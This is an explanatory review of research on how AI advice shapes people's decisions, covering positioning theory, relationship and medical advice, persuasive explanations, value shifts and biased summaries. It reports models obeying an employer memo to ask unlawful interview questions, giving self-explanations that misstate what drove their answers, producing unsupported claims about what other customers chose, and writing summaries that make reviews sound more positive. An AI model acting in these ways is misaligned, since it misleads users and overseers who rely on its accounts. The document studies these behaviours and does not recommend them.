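Under pressure from this memo and three others, the models chose unlawful questions more often when the questions sounded relevant to the job. They selected the question about childcare arrangements in 12.85% of trials and "How many children do you have?" in 4.89%. An assumption about who looks after children can be mistaken for a practical question about attendance or for helpful negotiation advice.

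An employer could put its own policy into the prompt of a career coach it offers to staff, just as a developer can instruct a model to act in the user's interest. *HireWatch* did not test advice to employees, but it tested whether a second instruction could counteract the memo. A reminder that named the relevant laws and told the reader not to ask about protected characteristics reduced the HR professionals' rate from 11.63% to 1.89%. With the same memo, it reduced the models' rates by a median of 10.59 percentage points.

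Adding the text of the laws to the reminder made little further difference. Nghiem and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may already have the legal information and need an instruction to apply it. On that reading, the memo led many of the models to put the company's policy first even though they still had that information.

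## How does the wording of advice place the person who asks?

When an employee asks a model how to deal with a demanding manager, the model could phrase the same suggestion as an order, a permission or a tentative idea. Each wording places the employee differently because it implies something different about what they are entitled to do.

Bronwyn Davies and Rom Harré proposed the concept of positioning in 1990 because they found the concept of a role too static. A role such as "mother" comes with established expectations, while a position can change from one sentence to the next. In *Posicionamiento*, the Spanish translation of their article, Davies and Harré (1999) explain that speakers can position themselves or each other, with or without intending to.

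In their main example, a man and a woman at a winter conference search an unfamiliar city for a pharmacy because she is ill. When they give up, he apologises for having brought her all this way in her condition. She answers that he didn't bring her, because she chose to come. He meant to be sympathetic, as a nurse might be to a patient. She had seen them as two travellers on a shared adventure, but heard a powerful man talking to a helpless woman. Her objection positioned him as a sexist, which offended him.

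The words of the apology alone don't determine which position it gave her. Similarly, a careful reader can describe the position a model's answer offers, but the user may accept it, resist it or never notice it.

Positions come with rights and duties. Moghaddam and Harré, quoted in University at Buffalo's *What is Positioning Theory?*, write that people use words to "ascribe rights" and "place duties on others". The right to say what someone should do is called deontic authority, a concept Stevanovic and Peräkylä developed for the study of conversation in 2012. Stevanovic's *Deontic authority* (2023) distinguishes it from epistemic authority, which concerns knowledge. A doctor may have epistemic authority over what a scan shows, while the patient keeps deontic authority over whether to have an operation.

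People have deontic authority, the right to determine what others should do, only if those others accept it. Using "must" or "should" isn't enough to establish it. A model that writes "you must resign" has this authority only over users who treat it as having it. Sharma and colleagues look for conversations in which users treat Claude as an authority.

### One suggestion in six wordings

Suppose an employee asks what to do about her manager messaging her most evenings. The table shows six invented replies. All suggest the same step except the one about what she deserves.

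| Wording | Reply | Position it offers her |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "You must leave his messages until morning." | Someone under instruction |
| Recommendation | "I suggest leaving his messages until morning." | Someone weighing another person's opinion |
| Permission | "You're allowed to leave his messages until morning." | Someone with a right she may have doubted |
| Praise | "You're so dedicated! Even a star employee can leave messages until morning." | Someone the model is grading on her devotion to work |
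| Hedging | "It might be worth considering whether some messages could wait until morning." | Someone whose free time is open to discussion |
| Entitlement | "You deserve evenings to yourself." | Someone with a fair complaint but no next step |

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a study of how models interpret obligation, contrasts "must" and "have to" with weaker words such as "recommend", "suggest" and "consider". But the strongest wording doesn't always make the most difference. If she believed she had to reply to the messages, the permission in the table may matter most to her, even though it leaves her free to answer them. It also implies that the model can grant that permission, and it would be wrong if her contract requires her to be available in the evening.

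Even warm praise is a form of evaluation. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, four mental health professionals reviewed conversations between 19 people and a GPT-4 chatbot that helped them question and replace unhelpful thoughts. The professionals objected to misplaced praise and saw a power imbalance in the chatbot's leading questions and evaluative language. In the table, the model praises the employee's dedication, which may be what keeps her answering messages. Praising her for protecting her evenings would judge her by a different standard.

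Models seem to use the language of obligation less than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that AI-generated text contained fewer modal verbs of positive obligation than contemporary human writing in every comparison, including one with eleven models. It argues that this changes the normative signal even when the content of the advice is the same. Using "should" less often could give users more freedom to decide, but it could also deprive them of encouragement they need.

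### Relationship advice from a forum and from models

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares models' advice with people's on 11,565 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. For each post, van Nuenen compared the highest-voted comment of at least 200 characters with replies from four inexpensive models: DeepSeek v3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. The models received only the text of the post, without any instructions.

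In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour, told her "You are allowed to have friends" and advised her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano's reply described "a really challenging dynamic", called her frustration understandable, and suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries. The comment presents her as having rights that don't depend on her husband's approval, whereas the model's reply makes her responsible for improving the marriage.

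Van Nuenen measured this difference on a four-level scale. From highest to lowest, the levels are explicit authorization ("you can leave"), conditional authorization ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), affirmation of value ("you deserve better") and empathy ("that sounds really hard"). The first two levels count as action language and the last two as validation. The forum's comments contained about five action phrases for every validation phrase, while the models' replies contained about four validation phrases for every action phrase.

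The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, so they seemed to identify many of the same problems. Van Nuenen argues that they identified harm but did not tell the people asking that they could act on it.

The reversed ratio may exaggerate how much permission the models withheld. The reversal comes mainly from empathy phrases, which the models used more than 100 times as often as the forum did. If empathy made up a fifth of the forum's validation phrases, a hundredfold increase in empathy would turn 5:1 into about 1:4, even if the models gave just as much permission. The word lists also sometimes overcount permission, because they treat "it's okay to" as permission to act even in a phrase like "it's okay to feel hurt."

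Prompts to consider a partner's perspective were also more common in the models' advice than on the forum. Ministral used such phrases at 32 times the forum's rate, but the forum's rate was only 0.01 per 1,000 characters, so even Ministral used only about one in every 3,000 characters.

### When most commenters say to leave

A second measure, the leave ratio, is the share of leave words, such as "leave", "divorce" and "break up", among all leave and stay words. Stay words include "communicate", "forgive" and "couples therapy". A ratio of 0.87 means that 87% of the counted words were leave words, not that 87% of replies recommended leaving.

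Van Nuenen calculated it for all the posts and for 153 high-consensus posts, in which at least 70% of the qualifying comments contained leave words. Many of these high-consensus posts described controlling behaviour, infidelity or threats to safety.

| Posts | Top comments | Gemini | DeepSeek | Ministral | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 153 high-consensus | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

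On the high-consensus posts, the models averaged 0.46, about half the forum's ratio. The gap was largest where the forum was most certain, so Van Nuenen concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models' advice gets, no matter how clear the situation is.

The figures don't quite support a fixed ceiling. The models' average was 51% of the forum's on all posts and 53% on the high-consensus ones, so their language shifted towards leaving in roughly the same proportion as the forum's. The absolute gap grew from 0.28 to 0.41, but van Nuenen selected the 153 high-consensus posts using the same list of leave words, which guaranteed a high ratio in the forum's comments but not in the models' replies.

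A better test uses 891 posts that all four models had placed in harm-related categories when sorting posts by topic. For these posts, the leave ratio was 0.64 for the forum and 0.39 for the models. This gap of 0.25 is only slightly smaller than the gap for all posts, which supports van Nuenen's main claim that recognising harm isn't enough to make these models as direct as the forum.

Human judges also confirmed the general direction. They compared 50 pairs of replies and rated the human-written reply as more in favour of leaving in 76% of them.

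### Withheld permission or justified restraint?

Someone in a controlling relationship may already know they deserve better but doubt they are allowed to leave. Advice to understand their partner's perspective may repeat what the partner has been telling them. On this reading, the models' cautious advice leaves out something the person needs.

The models may instead be right not to tell a stranger to end a relationship after hearing only one side of the story. Commenters can't find out what the writer left out, or check whether she has money and somewhere to live. Van Nuenen acknowledges these problems and doesn't treat the forum as a standard of good advice.

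The forum is also an extreme comparison, because its users vote up blunt, confident replies. Friends or counsellors might sound more like the models. Controlling behaviour made up 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts, so strong agreement may reflect a familiar type of story as much as the severity of the case. Blunt replies also don't always favour the person asking. When a man resented that he, rather than his girlfriend, would pay most of the cost of a house, the top comment told him, "You sound selfish", while a model thanked him for sharing his feelings.

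Restraint is a good reason not to order someone to leave, but a weaker reason to suggest an open conversation, as the models did. That advice to the woman with the controlling husband also relies on her account alone, and it assumes that talking to him is safe. A more restrained reply could give her permission without telling her what to do. It could say that she is free to leave and doesn't have to decide today, then ask whether she feels safe and has somewhere to go.

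The models could write more directly. When van Nuenen told them to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in leave recommendations shrank by 38% and the gap in hedging by 48%. DeepSeek told one user to "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano still hedged. But the gap in permission grew by 77%, because the replies contained even more validation. Van Nuenen considers safety training a plausible cause of the models' default style but can't separate its effects from those of the training text. None of the four models was among the strongest available, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

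### Putting the patient at the centre

Doctors' advice can also acknowledge a patient's situation without giving the patient much say. *Unlikely Storyteller* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' replies in 1,000 Chinese online consultations with replies from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The model answered each patient twice, once without special instructions and once with a short prompt asking for storytelling, empathy, personalisation and clarity.

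Doctors organised their explanation around the patient's experience, rather than presenting only medical information, in 49.9% of replies. The model did so in essentially all of its replies, even without the prompt. But it considered the patient's preferences in only 20.6% of its unprompted replies, compared with 15.0% for doctors.

Wang and colleagues attribute the model's near-perfect score to a script. The model acknowledged the patient politely, added a phrase such as "in your routine" and then made a recommendation. The doctors often mentioned one fact about the patient's life, such as plans to have children, before giving brief instructions. They may also have been short of time.

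With the special prompt, the model considered preferences in 54.2% of replies, often by offering alternatives that began "if you prefer". This gives patients a larger part in the decision if the alternatives are available where they live. Some patients may have expressed no preference, so even ideal replies might not reach 100%. An AI model made the first labels, and a human expert then reviewed and corrected them.

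The unprompted replies contained less empathy than the relationship study might suggest, and 68.8% had no supportive statement. Heavy validation may therefore depend on the model or the subject. Hedging can also vary with the patient. For example, Claude gave firm answers less often to people who feared aneurysm treatment.

Telling patients that a decision is theirs doesn't always give them more control. *It's your choice to make* (Toerien, 2026) studies exchanges in British neurology consultations in which the doctor and the patient each tried to hand the decision to the other. Doctors sometimes tried to hand it over to let the patient make a choice that others might consider second-best, and sometimes to keep pursuing the option they had recommended. Similarly, when a model ends every answer with "the choice is yours", the phrase could leave the decision to the user or just add a polite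 formula to a firm recommendation.

### Four kinds of doctor

In 1992, Emanuel and Emanuel described four models of the doctor–patient relationship. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could imitate each of them in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*.

A paternalistic doctor decides what is best for the patient and puts that judgment above the patient's preferences. An informative doctor gives the patient the facts and leaves them to apply their own values. An interpretive doctor also helps the patient work out what those values are. A deliberative doctor acts more like a friend or teacher, discussing which health-related values are worth pursuing and sometimes trying to persuade the patient.

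Zohny and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast tumour and asked it to write a conversation in each style. The style changed the treatment as well as the tone. The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the breast and urged her to act promptly. The informative doctor compared surgery, radiation and drug treatments. The interpretive doctor asked what mattered most to her, learned that she wanted to keep working and be there for her children, and helped her look for a plan that avoided chemotherapy. The deliberative doctor proposed removing only the tumour, followed by radiation and hormone therapy.

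Even the informative doctor went beyond the facts by saying that removing the breast "may provide peace of mind". A system can also be paternalistic without sounding bossy. Zohny and colleagues cite criticism of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they extended life rather than by quality of life.

The demonstration shows that GPT-4, now an old model, could imitate the styles, but not that it could use them well with patients. It also wrote the patient's lines, so it made up the values that its doctors took into account. Its imitation of the deliberative style is the least convincing. The doctor was supposed to suggest why some values are worthier than others, but in the published excerpts the doctor mostly asks which ones the patient prefers.

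Zohny and colleagues propose letting patients choose a style, which would give them a say in the role a model gives them. They warn that the choice could reinforce patients' existing habits. A patient who tends to defer to experts might choose the paternalistic doctor and defer even more, while one who values independence might choose the informative doctor, who may not challenge a mistaken assumption. They therefore built another chatbot to explain the trade-offs before patients choose, although its wording could favour one of the four styles.

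## Do the reasons a model gives change whether people follow it?

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes an explanation, which answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?", from a justification, which answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" If a model tells a user that it recommends job X "because it pays more", that reason can be a false explanation and still a good justification, if pay matters most to the user.

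The difference matters because a model can write reasons to fit an answer it already has. As the advocacy test showed, a model that argues well for job X might have argued just as well for job Y. The argument may also omit what decided the answer, such as a drug advertisement in the prompt. And the reasons can include a consideration that had little effect on the answer, as when models acknowledged patients' values in every trial but changed their recommendations only modestly.

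Researchers disagree about how far a model's account of itself can be trusted. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model produces its explanation the same way it produces its answer, with no separate access to how the answer arose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. For all 18 models tested, reading a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

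But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reader convinced by this principle would have adopted a rule that the model did not apply.

Human readers may also overestimate how much they learn from a model's explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

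### The footbridge dilemma, with and without reasons

If people follow advice because its reasons convince them, they should follow it less often when the reasons are removed. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a test of this from May 2023 using the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Participants read advice and then judged whether pushing the stranger was right.

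The researchers varied three things: whether the advice was for or against sacrificing one person to save five, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". This gave eight groups. ChatGPT had written all the advice in December 2022, and the researchers deleted its argument to create the versions without reasons. The results cover the 1,269 people who correctly identified the advisor and the advice afterwards.

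| Named advisor | Reasons given | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved when advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The direction of the advice made a large difference in every row, but giving reasons had no significant effect. ChatGPT's influence was, if anything, smaller when it gave reasons. A rough 95% interval for the effect of reasons, calculated from the group sizes, is a 25-point loss of influence to a 3-point gain, so a large boost is unlikely.

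The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far either recommendation moved people from what they would have judged on their own. The exclusions may also have inflated the gaps, because people who ignored the advice were probably less likely to remember it. The question put to ChatGPT, about sacrificing one person to save five, already contains the main argument for pushing, so people who read only the recommendation could easily have supplied that reason themselves.

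### Following first and justifying afterwards

Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice did not lead more people to follow it, although it raised the advice's plausibility rating from 3.29 to 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants gave their ratings after making their judgment. Based on these ratings, the researchers suggest that people find a moral dilemma unpleasant, accept any advice that settles it, and look for reasons afterwards.

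Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the advisor's moral authority lower than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19). Yet they rated the advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the text was the same. Krügel and colleagues infer that people who could not credit a chatbot with moral authority credited its advice with plausibility instead. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research on similar after-the-fact reasoning, in which people gave convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter had secretly altered.

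However, people may have decided how plausible the advice was before they made their judgment, even though they were asked about it afterwards. The researchers reject the possibility that people followed ChatGPT because they found it plausible, arguing that this would mean random assignment had failed. But the ChatGPT label was one of the things they varied, and it could have made the advice seem more plausible from the start, perhaps because people expect a machine to be impartial. The experiment also did not measure distress or relief, or include an easier question for comparison. The idea that people were escaping from a dilemma is therefore a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

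### When arguments do change judgments

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that a model's arguments can change people's judgments even about everyday matters. They took 100 multiple-choice common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they kept the correct answer (here, the bedroom) and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each. People then gave a total of 3,000 ratings, each time seeing an answer with one or both arguments and rating its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

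Palta and colleagues found that people rated answers as more plausible when they saw an argument for the answer than when they saw one against it. The average ratings were 3.33 and 2.28 for questions about social situations, and 3.39 and 2.62 for general questions. The researchers also compared these ratings with those from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. Opposing arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than one point. Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 to 0.44. The researchers suggest that when readers see an argument that an obvious answer is plausible, they conclude that it is merely plausible.

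The contrast with the footbridge experiment comes partly from what the researchers measured. Arguments raised plausibility ratings in that experiment too, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, but they had no visible effect on the yes-or-no judgment, which a small change of opinion would often leave unchanged.

The explicit recommendation probably matters too. Everyone in the footbridge experiment learned which side the advisor favoured, and the argument only added support for that side. Palta and colleagues' raters received no recommendation, so the argument was also their only indication of which answer to favour. GPT-4o's argument against the bedroom began by calling it "an implausible choice", and that phrase alone might have lowered the ratings.

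The task could also contribute. An argument about the bedroom can mention something the reader overlooked, such as that many people share one, whereas the considerations in the footbridge dilemma are obvious from the start. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give people the same questions with a recommendation, an argument, both or neither, and record a rating and a decision.

### A green fact and a green benefit

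A reason can also influence a choice through its wording. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested this in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* with 529 people, of whom 262 chose an instant coffee and 267 chose a hotel. Participants first selected and ranked the features they wanted. A recommender then offered four options that matched their most important wishes equally well. Two had an environmental advantage, such as recyclable packaging for coffee or a sustainability certificate for hotels.

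Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two sentences supporting each option. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions, which differed in what the text for the two greener options said about the environment. The examples in the table are for coffee, but the percentages combine both products.

| Reason given for the greener options | Example | Chose a greener option |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's preferences only | No mention of the environment | 51% |
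| Plain environmental fact | "it uses post-consumer recycled packaging" | 54% |
| Environmental benefit | "gives materials a second life and supports a cleaner future" | 69% |
| What other customers chose | "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging" | 67% |

Stating the fact alone did not significantly change people's choices. Adding a description of its benefit more than doubled the odds of a greener choice compared with stating the fact alone. The effect of mentioning other customers was less certain, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.05 to 2.93. People rated the text as more helpful even when it only stated the fact, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown that the fact alone had no significant effect on their choices.

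These sentences worked as justifications but did a poor job of explaining why products were recommended. The recommender scored products only on the user's stated preferences and always took two from each group, so recyclable packaging gave a product no advantage. Halimeh and colleagues checked that the packaging claims and certificates were genuine. The claims about other customers are more troubling, because the published prompt gave Claude no data on what anyone had bought. A platform that copied this method could be making up claims about which products are popular.

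The choices were hypothetical, so nobody paid for coffee or a room. A sustainability badge appeared next to the greener options in all three versions that mentioned the environment, so it can't explain the differences among them, but a pilot study found that text without a badge had a much weaker effect. The researchers also designed the options to be nearly tied, which makes a choice easier to influence. Describing the benefit made the decision feel 0.84 points less difficult on a seven-point scale, so reasons may help people settle a close choice. The researchers treated concern for nature as a stable trait and did not test whether the reasons changed it.

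### Persuasive reasons for right and wrong predictions

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can also check whether people were right to follow the model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and half whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation of the prediction, while the others read one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

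Marusich and colleagues found that people agreed with a model's prediction significantly more often when it came with neutral reasons than when it came alone. The increase for somewhat persuasive reasons fell just short of significance, and agreement tapered off when the wording became extreme. The team had expected more persuasive reasons to produce more agreement. Reasons did not significantly change accuracy.

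Further analysis suggested that the extra agreement didn't help because reasons increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones. People still agreed with correct predictions more often than with wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Participants also learned whether they were right after every prediction, which most people who ask for advice never do.

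Reasons can improve decisions when readers can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They got 72.5% right when they saw a model's answer and explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its answer. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the logic, whereas a description of a student isn't enough to tell whether the student will pass. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

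### Reasons as a safeguard

The reasons a model gives for its recommendations only weakly protect people from advice that doesn't suit them. Someone who reads "take job X because it pays more" can notice that the advice puts pay first and reject it if they care more about stability. But this only works if people decide whether to follow advice based on the quality of the reason. In the footbridge experiment, people followed a recommendation just as readily when it came without reasons. In the prediction task, reasons seem to have made people accept more errors. In the shopping experiment, the same fact had a different effect when Claude described it as a benefit.

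Showing people arguments against a recommendation might protect them better, since opposing arguments had the largest effect on Palta and colleagues' raters. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly propose that models give people arguments to evaluate, such as the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and leave the decision to them. But opposing arguments can also mislead. Those that GPT-4o wrote on request made people doubt correct answers. Even when raters saw arguments for both sides, their ratings still fell by about 0.4 points on average.

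The four experiments also do not show whether people adopt the values in the reasons they read. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that someone can agree with a recommendation and still reject the reasons for it. Researchers could test the safeguard directly by asking job-seekers what matters most to them, giving them all the same recommendation, and varying whether the stated reason matches that priority. If those who put stability first were as likely to accept the recommendation when the reason was higher pay as when it was stability, showing them the value premise would not have protected them.

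## Can a model that recommends nothing still shift a decision?

Advice without a recommendation can still favour some priorities over others, because the model raises some considerations and leaves out others. Most experiments on influence give people an explicit recommendation, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a conversation without one changes what people say matters to them.

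Their 200 US participants went through three phases. In each, they read a real dilemma posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The first and third phases involved no AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 150 of them, 50 per model, to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

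All three models received the same instructions, which named no values and told them to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, argue for any value or settle the dilemma. Every conversation began with the same question, about the main things to weigh. People could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes.

### One job offer on Schwartz's circle

In one of the dilemmas, someone has been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city. They prefer the city they live in now, and their partner likes it too.

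The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges human values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides conflict. The table shows the four broad groups of values and what each might favour in this dilemma.

| Group of values | What matters | What it might favour | Half of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences | Trying life in a new city | Personal |
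| Self-enhancement | Achievement, status | Taking the senior job | Personal |
| Self-transcendence | Other people's welfare | Putting the partner's wishes first | Social |
| Conservation | Security, tradition | Keeping a settled life | Social |

Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The other two dilemmas also set personal values against social ones. In one, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the other, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away, but his family relies on him for half the rent and for looking after a younger sibling who has a learning disability.

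In the questionnaire, respondents rate short descriptions of people from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues subtracted each respondent's average rating for ten social items from their average for seven personal ones. A score of zero means the respondent gave equal weight to both kinds of item. Rating everything one point higher leaves the score unchanged, so it reflects priorities rather than general enthusiasm.

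### A shift that faded within one task

At first, all four groups gave slightly more weight to social values than to personal ones. After the conversations, the three groups that had talked to a model gave slightly more weight to personal values. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini.

A person would shift by 0.43 points if they rated three of the seven personal items one step higher and changed nothing else. The shifts were between 0.37 and 0.51 of a standard deviation (*d*), the usual spread between people. If 100 people stood in order of personal focus, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle past roughly 14 to 20 others. Rahman and colleagues note that these shifts are within the range found in earlier experiments that tried to change people's priorities, for example by naming particular values.

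Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the value people place on achievement and status, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Their raw ratings for self-transcendence, which covers concern for others, fell by at most 0.2 points.

By the end of the third phase, which took about six minutes, the three groups were within 0.1 points of the control group, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Between the second and third phases, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the three groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group, so part of the narrowing came from the control group. With only 50 people per group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

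The third phase used a new dilemma, so it shows only that the shift did not carry over to another decision. People who returned to the first dilemma might still have seen it differently. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who asks a model about a job offer and replies to the employer right away.

The conversations changed the priorities people reported, but Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended, so it is unknown whether more people advised taking the job.

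### What stayed in people's own advice

The conversations did affect the advice. Any two texts about the same dilemma will share some words, so the researchers compared each person's advice with the messages from their own conversation and with those another participant had received from the same model about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation. The advice was also closer in meaning to that conversation. The longest run of shared content words averaged only about one and a half words, so people were not copying whole sentences.

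Yet the researchers found no sign that the advice became more alike. People asked different things and seem to have drawn on their own conversations. When the researchers removed what each conversation had in common with others about the same dilemma, people's advice still resembled what was left of their own. People can also shift in the same direction and still reach different conclusions. Someone devoted to their family could give ambition a little more weight and still advise staying, while someone who was already ambitious could advise leaving with more conviction.

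The comparison may have hidden some convergence, because everyone in the control group with the same dilemma read identical text, which could also have made their advice more alike.

People's opinions of the models did not predict who shifted. Participants rated their model on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, these ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in people's shifts, which could be due to chance. The control group rated its fixed text about as highly as the other participants rated the models. The ratings measured approval, and when a model recommends nothing, there is no obvious pressure for people to approve of or resent. Someone could find the conversation useful whether or not it changed their priorities.

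It was also hard to tell which individuals had shifted. Each phase used a different version of the questionnaire, and average scores for openness and self-enhancement differed between versions by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the shift itself. The researchers balanced the versions across groups, so differences between versions can't explain the group difference, but they could hide a modest link between a person's ratings and their shift.

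### The model or the conversation?

The control group's text came from the same three models, appeared under the same "Thinking partner" label, and only restated considerations already in the dilemma. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a live conversation relative to a fixed AI-written text, not relative to no AI. The conversation differed from the text in several ways, any of which could have caused the shift.

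One possible cause is that a thinking partner asks people questions. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to reflect on their values was enough to change the priorities they reported. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) examined a different kind of judgment, testing 3,793 adults in the UK and US on problems that invite common errors, such as continuing with something because they have already spent money on it. One group saw AI advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decisions. The researchers found that AI could reduce such errors, but its effect depended on its design and the type of error.

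Talking could itself have caused the shift. People who talked to a model spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second phase, and they had to put their thoughts into words. Talking to a friend or a few minutes of writing might have had the same effect. The control group also moved towards personal values, which suggests that working through several of these dilemmas may be enough to cause some change.

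Two other experiments that Rahman and colleagues cite bear on this explanation. Teng and colleagues found that neutral chats with a chatbot did not change people's moral judgments, so talking to a machine may not be enough unless the subject is relevant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that a deliberately biased writing assistant changed attitudes more when it was interactive than when people read the same suggestions as static text.

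Rahman and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the models' own values affected which considerations they emphasised. Earlier studies found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which give more weight to individual achievement. In line with this, all three models moved people in nearly the same direction around Schwartz's circle, within about 10 degrees of one another.

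But the three conversations also shared their instructions, opening question and dilemmas, so they could have had similar effects even if the models had no values in common. The researchers do not report how much of each conversation was about the career and how much was about the partner, which would be the most direct evidence of a slant. People who received more words from the model did not shift further, which is evidence that the amount of AI text did not cause the shifts, though the choice of considerations still could have.

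Two more groups would help separate these explanations. One could read a transcript of someone else's conversation, so that they see the considerations the model selected without talking to it. The other could spend the same time writing answers to fixed questions, without a model. If the transcript readers shifted as much as the people who had talked to the model, its choice of considerations would be the more likely cause. If the group answering fixed questions shifted as much, the effect might not depend on the model.

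### Summaries that change a review's tone

A summary doesn't recommend anything either, but the model selects what to keep. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models, all small or now old, summarise news interviews and Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

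This figure is an average across reviews and interviews, although *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's own account of the research, applies it to reviews. For reviews alone, the six models' published rates average about 22%.

Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In their reply to reviewers, the researchers report that the labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on the original and the summary were independent, the two labels would differ in up to about 15% of pairs even if every summary were faithful. The true figure is probably lower, because the model will often make the same mistake on both a hard-to-classify review and its summary.

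Four of the models toned down praise more often than they added it, according to an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* The most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6% to 7% of review summaries for three models and 21% for the fourth. Only about 4% of summaries became positive.

Summaries on commercial sites may be different. Quan and Shen (*Soft Deception by Design*, 2026) studied AI summaries of reviews for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor. Holtz, who discussed their work at a US Federal Trade Commission event, reports that the summaries had a positive bias.

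A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that summarising always involves choices about emphasis, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. The researchers answered that a summary of a review should keep the writer's judgment. That is a reasonable standard for a single review, but the study can't show whether people would meet it more often than models do.

### Where the 32% comes from

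The same reviewer pointed out that nobody had tested whether the changes affected people's decisions, so the researchers added an experiment with 70 participants. Some read original reviews of products such as headsets and radios, while others read AI summaries, all of which had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% of the time after reading an original review.

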